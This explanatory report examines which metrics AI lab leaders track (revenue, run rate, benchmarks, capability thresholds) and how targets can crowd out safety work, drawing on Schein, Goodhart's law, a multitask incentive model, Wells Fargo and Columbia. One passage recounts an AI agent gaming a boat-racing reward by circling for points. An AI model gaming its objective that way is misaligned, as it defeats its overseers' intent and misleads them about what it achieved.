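# Metrics and targets that leaders track at AI labs, and what they show about priorities

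## What leaders measure, and why staff read it as a priority

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The main ones in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Their executives follow a fairly small set of numbers from week to week. These include revenue, users and spending on equipment, which any technology business tracks, and measures specific to AI, such as a model's score on a standard test or the level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised extra safeguards.

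Outsiders study these numbers to learn which goal a company will put first when two conflict. A published commitment to safety does not settle that, because staff judge priorities by much more than what their employer publishes. According to an influential account in organisational psychology, what leaders measure is one of the main cues employees use.

### Schein's account of how culture spreads

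In *Organizational Culture* (1990), the MIT social psychologist Edgar Schein defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. If the assumptions work well enough, the group comes to regard them as valid and teaches them to newcomers as the right way to see things.

Schein divided the ways leaders instil such assumptions into primary and secondary ones. The primary ones start with what leaders pay attention to, measure and control, followed by how they react to crises, the example they set, and their criteria for rewarding, hiring, promoting and dismissing people. The secondary ones include the organisation chart, procedures, buildings, company legends and, last on the list, formal creeds and charters. On this view, a mission statement can reinforce a culture that leaders have already created by other means, but it does little to create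 one.

Staff cannot observe what their chief executive believes, so they judge her priorities by which figure she asks about every Monday, which one she never mentions, and what happens to a colleague who misses a goal.

Schein and Schein (2016) devote a chapter of *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (fifth edition) to how leaders embed and transmit culture. They point out that leaders decide whether to press their beliefs on an organisation mainly based on whether it is currently succeeding, although many of those beliefs have consequences that appear much later. A habit of shipping products fast will therefore tend to become entrenched in a growing company, whether or not the habit caused the growth.

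Schein divides what an observer can find in an organisation into three levels. Artifacts are whatever one can see and hear, from the dress code to the annual report. Espoused values are what members say they believe in. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a National Academies report on safety management in US aviation, includes mission statements, written policies and public statements in this category. The third and deepest level is the assumptions that people act on, usually without putting them into words. An enacted value is one that an observer would infer from conduct alone, and it may differ from the espoused value. Schein advised investigators to look for places where conduct doesn't match what members say, and to examine those places closely.

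Two companies in his case studies thought of themselves as a family but meant different things by it. At the first, a fast-growing American technology firm still under its founder, it meant that members would protect one another after mistakes, and staff were expected to do the right thing even if that meant disobeying the boss. At the second, a European chemical firm about a century old, it meant a hierarchy in which children obey. A junior engineer who thought a product unsafe would have had very different prospects at the two firms, and an outsider could not have learned this from the word "family" in a charter.

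Schein wrote in 1990 that researchers of organisational culture were still looking for hypotheses rather than testing them. Much of his own evidence came from consulting, which he thought gave access to the rooms where leaders make policy but lacked the rigour of quantitative work. The National Academies note that many experts rely on his theory. Still, the ranking of measurement above mission statements is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measured effect.

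### The life of a number

A metric is a number that an organisation records regularly about its work. A target is a value of a metric that leaders ask staff to reach, usually by a set date. A gate is a condition that staff must meet before a step such as training or release may go ahead. A team that misses a target explains why and carries on, but a team that fails a gate has to stop until it passes or someone with the authority waives the condition.

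Anyone who chooses a metric leaves things out, often those that are slow or awkward to count. Leaders then set a target, check the number at regular meetings such as a weekly review or a quarterly board meeting, and respond with praise, a bonus, more computing power for the team or an unpleasant conversation. Staff see these responses and shift their hours accordingly, which may make the number less informative, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

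Staff probably learn more from how leaders react than from the schedule of meetings. In Schein's example, a group member attacks the leader, the leader retaliates, the others stay silent, and the offender apologises. Within a few moments the group has a norm that nobody attacks the leader. If this happens again, the norm can become an assumption the group no longer discusses.

In an invented example, a team of ten is building a voice assistant that its company has promised to customers for 3 March. The plan includes a safety review of forty tests, which check how the assistant answers people who mention illness, self-harm or weapons. Each Monday a vice-president asks whether the team is on track for the launch date. She never asks about the tests, though she would be upset to learn that anyone took this for indifference. By mid-February the team has run twenty-two tests, and the assistant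 has failed four. The team lead has two of the failures fixed, files the other two as known issues, and moves the remaining eighteen tests to the week after launch. No one has told the team to skip any tests. The assistant launches on time, the vice-president thanks the team in front of the whole company, and a team sitting nearby concludes that the launch date matters more than the safety tests.

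Suppose instead that the review is a gate, so nobody can switch the assistant on until a reviewer from outside the team has signed off all forty tests. The team now has a reason to start testing in January, because it can't meet the 3 March date without that sign-off. But the gate isn't really put to the test until 3 March arrives with the review unfinished. The vice-president can then uphold it by moving the date, but if she signs a waiver, staff will treat the next review as paperwork.

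Paul O'Neill, under whom the aluminium company Alcoa combined a remarkable safety record with high profits between 1989 and 2000, seems to have had this difference in mind. The National Academies quote him: "Safety should never be a priority. It should be a prerequisite." A company can let a priority slip in a busy month, but it has to meet a prerequisite before work goes ahead.

### The numbers that recur

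Run rate is a projection of a full year's revenue from recent revenue, not money a company has booked. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews item that relies on one unnamed person and that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. With invented figures of $100 million in usage sales over 28 days and $20 million in monthly subscriptions, the run rate would be $1.3 billion plus $240 million, or $1.54 billion.

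Run rate and revenue can differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* put its revenue for the first half of that year at $16.3 billion. These figures can both be right, because run rate annualizes a recent month's sales, and Anthropic's sales were climbing so steeply that a recent month was unlike the months before it and might not resemble those after.

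Active users are the people who used a product at least once in a stated period, so the count depends on the period chosen. Someone who opens a chatbot every third week counts as a monthly user all year, but as a weekly user in only one week out of three. A company can therefore have a large monthly figure and a modest weekly one for the same product.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, so a model that solves 410 of 500 programming problems scores 82%. Release cadence is how often a company brings out new models or versions. Staff mostly experience it as a series of launch dates.

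Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mainly data centres and the chips inside them. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier and more than its $14.6 billion revenue for the quarter. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* attributes the increase largely to computing infrastructure. SpaceX also reported that its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier.

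A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Leaders ask staff to raise revenue or a benchmark score, but reaching a threshold brings obligations. Targets and thresholds can conflict within a single model, because general skill in biology or programming that raises its benchmark scores may also bring it closer to a threshold.

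### How the companies earn their money

What a company sells strongly affects which of these numbers its leaders look at first. Anthropic is the clearest case, since it has disclosed its finances. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for its Claude models by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains. For such a business, usage and revenue are nearly the same number. Individual subscriptions also bring in revenue. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, according to Hindustan Times.

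OpenAI sells monthly subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and charges businesses and developers to use its models. Its income is therefore closely tied to how many people use ChatGPT and what share of them pay.

Google and Meta, by contrast, earn most of their money from advertising, and Google also rents out computing through its cloud division. They can fund AI models from profits that have little to do with selling access to those models. They also have a long-standing interest in active users, because advertisers pay to reach people. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and resells Claude, so the two companies' interests overlap even though Google's Gemini models compete with Claude.

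xAI makes the chatbot Grok. It merged with SpaceX in a deal that put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). One might expect the AI revenue of the merged company to come from Grok. In fact SpaceX earns it mainly by renting data-centre capacity to other developers, Anthropic and Google among them, a business that Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) likens to a cloud provider's. A jump in SpaceX's AI revenue is thus a poor guide to how many people want to use its chatbot, and may even reflect demand for a competitor's.

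These differences in ownership also affect how much outsiders can see. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As public companies, both must now report regularly to investors. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

### From attention to priority

When leaders track a number, that is evidence that they are paying attention to what it measures. But they can have ordinary reasons to track something they would not put ahead of another goal.

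A company may track something because it has to. Schein describes an aerospace firm that had prided itself for some thirty years on trusting its employees, with flexible hours and no time clocks. Then investigators found that other firms in the industry had overcharged the government, and new legislation forced every contractor to install controls, including time clocks. A visitor who saw the clocks would have wrongly concluded that management distrusted its staff. A visitor could also wrongly conclude that a safety condition is unimportant to a company because no weekly figure tracks it, when the company treats the condition as a settled rule.

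More often, the problem is that the metrics rise together, so nobody has to choose between them. Amodei did once rank two of them, in an interview for a December 2025 cover story that Fortune later recalled: "I think I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Anthropic has since committed more than $500 billion to six computing partners over a decade, according to Daily Sabah. That doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a company that sells the use of its models needs computing power to earn revenue. But it means outsiders can't yet point to anything he has given up because of that preference.

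Choosing between goals is harder to avoid when one of them is safety. The National Academies describe safety culture as, at its core, the priority an organisation gives to safety. They add that in a private company this often means priority relative to other goals, because the company must make a profit to survive. An airline, for example, could be perfectly safe only if it stopped flying. Evidence that a company prioritises safety therefore has to include something it gave up, such as time, revenue or a product it could have sold.

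Anthropic's public statements include espoused values at their most formal. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes this as a duty to balance, which does not settle which interest takes priority in a given case. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over the safety of new systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In Schein's scheme, the charter is a secondary mechanism, and the promise remains an espoused value until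 Anthropic acts on it under pressure.

The same prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was struggling to keep up with demand for Claude, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported. A company in a race is reluctant to lose time, so the delay is stronger evidence of its priorities than the pledge. How much stronger depends on how long the delay lasted and what else was holding the model back. It would mean a good deal if it let a competitor launch first, but very little if it lasted two weeks and the company was waiting for chips anyway.

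## How a measured target can draw effort from unmeasured work

In the voice-assistant example, weekly questions about the launch date led the team to put off eighteen safety tests. Management scholars and economists have studied this kind of side effect since the 1970s, mostly in schools, factories and banks. They disagree about how often it outweighs the good that targets do. Two short equations can describe the mechanism.

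### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Steven Kerr's 1975 management paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gave the problem its best-known name. One of his examples was the university, which hopes that professors will teach well but promotes them for their publications. A professor who spends more time improving her lectures has less time for the articles that would get her promoted. Kerr saw professors who neglected their teaching as responding sensibly to a reward system that someone else had designed, rather than as lazy or dishonest. He listed a fascination with objective criteria among the causes. Managers like to reward what they can count, and articles are easier to count than good lectures.

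Kerr's word "folly" may be too harsh. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward system can be a wise way to do it. For instance, a company might reward fast launches because it believes its engineers are naturally careful and would otherwise never finish anything. But this works only if the engineers stay careful when all the rewards go to speed.

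### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the same year that Kerr wrote about how people behave, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about what happens to the measure itself. He was writing about monetary policy, where officials hoped to steer the economy using statistical relationships that had held in the past. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his claim that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

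*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates Goodhart's law with a campaign against rats in French colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed and supply more tails.

The psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the 1970s by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart's law. If a school drills its pupils for an exam, their marks become a poor guide to what they know, and they may also learn less than they would have from ordinary lessons.

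David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) separated four ways in which a measure can come apart from the goal behind it, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. Suppose a company judges its safety testers by how many flaws they report in a model before launch:

- **Regressional:** the measure and the goal are only imperfectly related. The tester with the highest count is probably good, but she may also have had a shoddy part of the model to test.
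- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at extreme values. Someone who reports thirty flaws has probably searched harder than someone who reports three, but a tester who reports three thousand may just be logging every odd answer.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal moved together without one causing the other. Experienced testers find more flaws and also give better advice on repairs. Handing novices a checklist may raise their counts without improving their advice.
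- **Adversarial:** people game the measure, for example by splitting one flaw into five reports.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the regressional kind seems the easiest to handle, because one can statistically discount high scores for the luck they probably contain. The extremal kind is more worrying because the change can come abruptly and with little warning.

Pushing too hard on a measure may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The danger is greater when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, because the most extreme scores can then be the ones with the largest gaps. A company therefore can't assume that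 a metric that worked well under mild pressure will still work well under strong pressure.

People who run AI companies have seen Goodhart's law in their own experiments. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, described a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It drove in circles to collect bonus points and never finished the race.

### The multitask model

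A target can do harm even if nobody games it and the number stays accurate, because effort spent on measured work may be taken from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this. An employer (the "principal") can't fully observe how hard a worker (the "agent") tries, and so bases pay on some measure of results. In most earlier models the worker had a single task, and the main drawback of a bonus was that it made her income depend partly on luck, which people dislike. When the worker has several tasks, a bonus also affects how she divides her attention among them.

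One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing. A factory that pays by the piece has a similar problem, since workers may turn out more goods of lower quality or neglect the machines.

In the general model, the worker chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task, at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy signals, with average value μ(t), and pays α for each unit of signal plus a fixed sum β. The worker's payoff is

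αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½·r·αᵀΣα

which is her expected wage, minus the cost of her effort, minus an allowance for risk. The allowance grows with her dislike of risk (r) and with the errors in the measurements (Σ). It is therefore expensive to attach strong rewards to a badly measured task.

A simpler version without the noise is enough to show how effort moves. An engineer chooses product effort e1 and safety effort e2 to maximise

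b1·e1 + b2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − k·e1·e2

Here b1 and b2 are the rewards for one more unit of product and safety work. They can include money, promotion, praise or her own satisfaction. The term with the squares measures the strain of effort, and it makes each further hour on a task more tiring than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one task makes work on the other harder, for instance because both need the same people in the same week.

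The engineer adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. For product work that means b1 = e1 + k·e2, and for safety work b2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving the two together gives

e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

| k | b1 (product reward) | b2 (safety reward) | e1 (product effort) | e2 (safety effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
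| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

When k is 0.5 and the rewards are equal, the engineer puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If her employer raises the product reward to 1.6, her safety effort falls to 0.27, although the reward for safety work hasn't changed. At a product reward of 2, she stops doing safety work, even though she and her employer may value safety as much as ever.

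The result reverses when k is negative, meaning that safety work makes product work easier. For example, a set of tests that catches dangerous answers might also help engineers find ordinary bugs. With k at −0.5, raising the product reward from 1 to 1.6 raises safety effort from 2 to 2.4. (If safer models also sell better, that would affect the rewards, not k.) Much of the argument over launch pressure at AI companies therefore depends on whether k is positive or negative, which probably varies between kinds of safety work. Reliability testing may well help the product team, but a month spent checking whether a model could assist with a biological weapon probably doesn't.

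Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on workers who mind only how much they work in total, not how they divide it between tasks (k = 1 here). Such a worker abandons whichever task pays less. If the employer can't measure that task, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonuses, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without them. The model is consistent with some everyday patterns, though other explanations could produce them too. A freelance writer may earn a fee per word while a staff reporter at the same publication draws a salary, and franchise owners have much stronger financial incentives than the managers of identical company-owned stores.

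The paper also considers remedies other than pay, such as dividing the work so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. A separate safety team follows this logic. Its members don't have to choose between working on a launch and running a test, though they may still have to compete with the product team for computing power.

Rules can also replace rewards. In the example with k at 0.5 and a product reward of 1.6, the employer could restore safety effort to 0.67 by raising the reward for safety work to 1.3. A gate that requires 0.67 units of safety work would have the same effect, and product effort would settle at 1.27 in both cases. With the gate, the employer doesn't have to work out the right reward for safety work, but someone must still be able to tell whether the engineer has done it.

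### The dispute over goal-setting

Management researchers have argued bitterly over how much this should worry managers. In *Goals gone wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that hundreds of studies, in many countries and settings, had found that specific, challenging goals improve performance, but they argued that managers prescribe goals too freely. They listed side effects including neglect of whatever the goal leaves out, distorted attitudes to risk, unethical behaviour and less learning.

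Some of their evidence came from corporate history. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour, and staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, on a tight deadline, and managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. Their evidence also included experiments. In one, students had to correct a paragraph that contained grammar and content mistakes. Students told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than students given a specific goal.

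Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most closely associated with goal-setting theory, replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes instead of a large experimental literature, which by their own count in 2002 covered more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants. The critics responded with *On good scholarship, goal setting, and scholars gone wild*.

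Locke and Latham are right that a few disasters can't show how often goals go wrong. Even a large number of successful experiments can't show this if they measured only the task that had the goal. In the worked example, raising the reward for product work more than doubles the effort spent on it, from 0.67 to 1.47. A researcher who recorded only that effort would report a success without seeing whether other work suffered.

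The practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. In Eller College of Management's *how should we be using goals* (2018), Ordóñez describes setting goals for small groups of laps to get through a mile swim. She compares goals to a powerful drug, which has real benefits but which one wouldn't hand out without thinking.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo had built its reputation on cross-selling, or persuading existing customers to take more products. Its retail division tracked sales on scorecards it updated daily. Each January, it raised the daily targets in a campaign called Jump into January, and bankers held back accounts from December to count them in the new month. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one with 13 could earn $800, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales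 Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned.

Many employees opened accounts that customers didn't need, and some opened accounts without customers' authorisation. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations. It paid regulators $185 million over as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Employees who had broken the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than the bonus. Many thought they could lose their job for missing a sales goal, so the reward b1 in the model was much larger than the bonus of a few hundred dollars a quarter.

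The bank also measured quality by tracking the share of new accounts that customers put money into. This "funding rate" fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010 the bank cut the bonuses of district managers whose rate was below a threshold, which was 85% that year. Staff then gamed this measure much as they had the sales figures. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above a guideline of 87.5%, but warned about the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Other employees moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look funded. A review of accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 found 1,534,280 that might fit this pattern. A company that adds a safety score to balance its launch targets runs the same risk, as the oil industry found with its injury statistics.

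The people in charge knew of the danger. A 2004 internal memo recorded that cases of staff manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. That same year Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the retail division through the worst years, wrote that a bank that rewarded only sales per day was "asking for trouble".

Funding rates recovered to over 95% by 2016, after the bank had slowed the growth of its sales goals and begun to police sales more closely. Because both changes came at about the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed to the recovery. The report was also written by people with an interest in the outcome. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that it largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal. That is a good reason to distrust the report's verdict on the directors, but a weaker reason to doubt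 its findings about the branches, which rest on interviews, internal documents and account data.

### NASA's date for the space station

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines whether a deadline for a different mission affected how managers dealt with foam.

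NASA had a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a shuttle carrying Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing political support if it missed the date. The deadline had looked realistic when managers approved it in 2001. By late summer 2002, delays had used up most of the slack, and meeting the deadline required ten flights in less than 16 months.

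"Days of margin", the spare days left in the schedule, became one of the main metrics by which NASA judged the shuttle and station programmes. The programme managers briefed the head of the agency every month, and the Node 2 margin typically took up more than half of the slides. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target launch date. To regain days, the programmes cut the scope of some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned work over the holidays. Employees received praise for each day they saved. In December 2002 managers reported that the most likely launch date was between 19 March and 19 April 2004, and on the same slide confirmed that the target was still 19 February.

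Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981. When a large piece came off the tank in October 2002, NASA managers could have declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required a specific part of the agency to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. They had done so every previous time they knew of foam loss from that part of the tank. This time they assigned an "action", a request to find the cause and propose a fix, which did not have to be finished before the next launch. They let its due date slip until after two more flights. Columbia was the second of those flights. While it was in orbit, the manager who chaired the mission team asked about the foam mostly because of what it might mean for the next launch.

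The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concludes that the commitment to the date influenced many decisions before the flight and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. NASA had been getting used to foam damage long before anyone chose the date, and managers had accepted it as a risk as early as 1992. The deadline probably made it harder for them to stop accepting that risk when doing so would have mattered most.

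Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the investigation, said that every manager had denied there was any pressure, while the workers, "to a person", reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The investigators concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the workers.

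## Revenue, market value and executive pay

Investigators could read Wells Fargo's scorecards and NASA's slides, but outsiders who study AI companies mostly have to rely on the financial numbers that executives publish and the companies' disclosures about how they pay those executives. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it at least three times, and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November.

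### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). An amendment of 2 November added the third quarter of 2026. It brought the total for nine months to $33.2 billion, thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, as ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reported. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the quarters in between:

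| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.05 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) drew attention to the last line. Growth of 47% in three months would be fast for most companies, but it was a slowdown for Anthropic. The company had warned investors about this in its October filing: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates" (quoted in IANS, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*).

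In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slower quarter mainly on the models. He says customers disliked several Claude releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, leaders who watch revenue also have to watch how soon the next model will be ready, so a revenue target can unintentionally put pressure on release dates.

Revenue also depends on what a company counts. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 through their cloud marketplaces and kept about $351 million in fees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic books those fees as an expense, and subtracting them from revenue instead would have made its 2025 revenue about 8% lower.

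Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint (2026), these customers probably include other AI developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic would lose those sales if it enforced its terms perfectly, which would make any revenue target harder to meet.

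### How a run rate can mislead

Suppose a company calculates its run rate as Anthropic reportedly does, by multiplying 28 days of usage sales by 13. Its customers normally buy $80 million of usage in that time. In one 28-day period, a bank spends an extra $20 million on a one-time job, having the model summarise its archive. The run rate for that period is 13 × $100 million, or $1.3 billion, of which the bank's job accounts for $260 million. Actual sales for the year are 13 × $80 million plus $20 million, or $1.06 billion.

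Anthropic's sales could swing in this way. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of the company's customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each.

When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be well above its revenue for the past year and well below its revenue for the next. Anthropic's run rate was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The prospectus now shows that its revenue was at most about $1.55 billion over the previous twelve months, or about a third of the run rate, and $19.7 billion over the next twelve, more than four times the run rate.

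Executives of a growing company have a reason to quote the run rate, since it is usually the largest figure they can honestly give for the size of the business. If sales were shrinking, they would have the same reason to quote last year's revenue. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the figure for run-rate revenue was left blank in Anthropic's October prospectus.

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) put its annual recurring revenue, a measure similar to run rate, at $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. The latest figure, which Axios reported from unnamed sources on 29 September 2026, is close to $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Press reports in mid-August had put the figure at just over $40 billion. The jump could reflect seven weeks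 of rapid sales growth or a change of definition.

So no named person vouches for OpenAI's number. The US securities regulator doesn't vouch for Anthropic's either, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But investors can sue over a materially false prospectus, so Anthropic's executives have a strong reason to get the figures right.

### Customers, retention and revenue per employee

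In the year to September 2026, the number of customers that each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

These counts are a weak guide to revenue. If every customer had spent only the minimum for its tier, the total would have been about $5.2 billion, while Anthropic's revenue over those twelve months was about $35 billion. The counts can also rise without any new customers, because existing ones cross the threshold as they use Claude more.

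Net revenue retention measures that second kind of growth. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting customers who have left as zero and excluding new ones. Anthropic's figure was about 900%, so customers who had spent $100 were now spending $900. Exame's *Receita da Anthropic salta 12 vezes, para US$ 17 bilhões* (2026) explains that the figure compares the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier and excludes individual subscribers. Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

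If the calculation covered every customer from the third quarter of 2025, those customers would account for about $12.4 billion, or 73%, of revenue a year later. The real share must be lower because of the excluded subscribers, but it is probably at least 60%, since subscriptions of all kinds made up 17% of revenue in 2025. Most of Anthropic's growth therefore seems to have come from existing customers using Claude far more.

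Retention can reach 900% even if a typical customer spends no more than before. For example, ten customers might each spend $10 million one year. If nine of them spend the same the next year and the tenth spends $810 million, the group's total rises from $100 million to $900 million, which is 900% retention.

Anthropic also reported revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. The measure leaves out the company's largest expense, computing, which equaled 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. It also falls when the company hires people who bring in no sales. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, so hiring 200 more to test models for dangerous abilities would lower its revenue per employee by nearly 4%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic manages its safety staff to raise this figure, but a leader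 who took it as a target would have a reason to hire fewer of them or dismiss some.

### Three measures of profit

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion, an operating loss of about $1.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion.

Most of the net loss came from notes that investors can convert into shares. The value of what Anthropic owed on the notes rose with the company's estimated value, and accounting rules treat that $94.3 billion increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. The operating loss excludes this increase and compares revenue with the cost of running the business. The adjusted figure also excludes some of those costs, including the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay.

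Operating profit or loss is probably the most useful figure for judging how much commercial pressure Anthropic is under. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to the cost of computing power that the company rented at short notice.

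### Executive pay at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

A public company has to disclose what it pays its executives and on what conditions, while the executives can choose which revenue figure to quote. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). This included $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in restricted stock units (shares promised to the holder once certain conditions are met), and $4.03 million in options to buy shares at a fixed price. Most of the rest paid for his security.

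Most of the target pay for Anthropic's executives is equity that vests over time if they stay. The stated aims are to retain them and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). The awards made in 2026 also carry a performance condition tied to going public, which is met when the registration of the share sale takes effect. Neither outlet reports a condition tied to safety or revenue.

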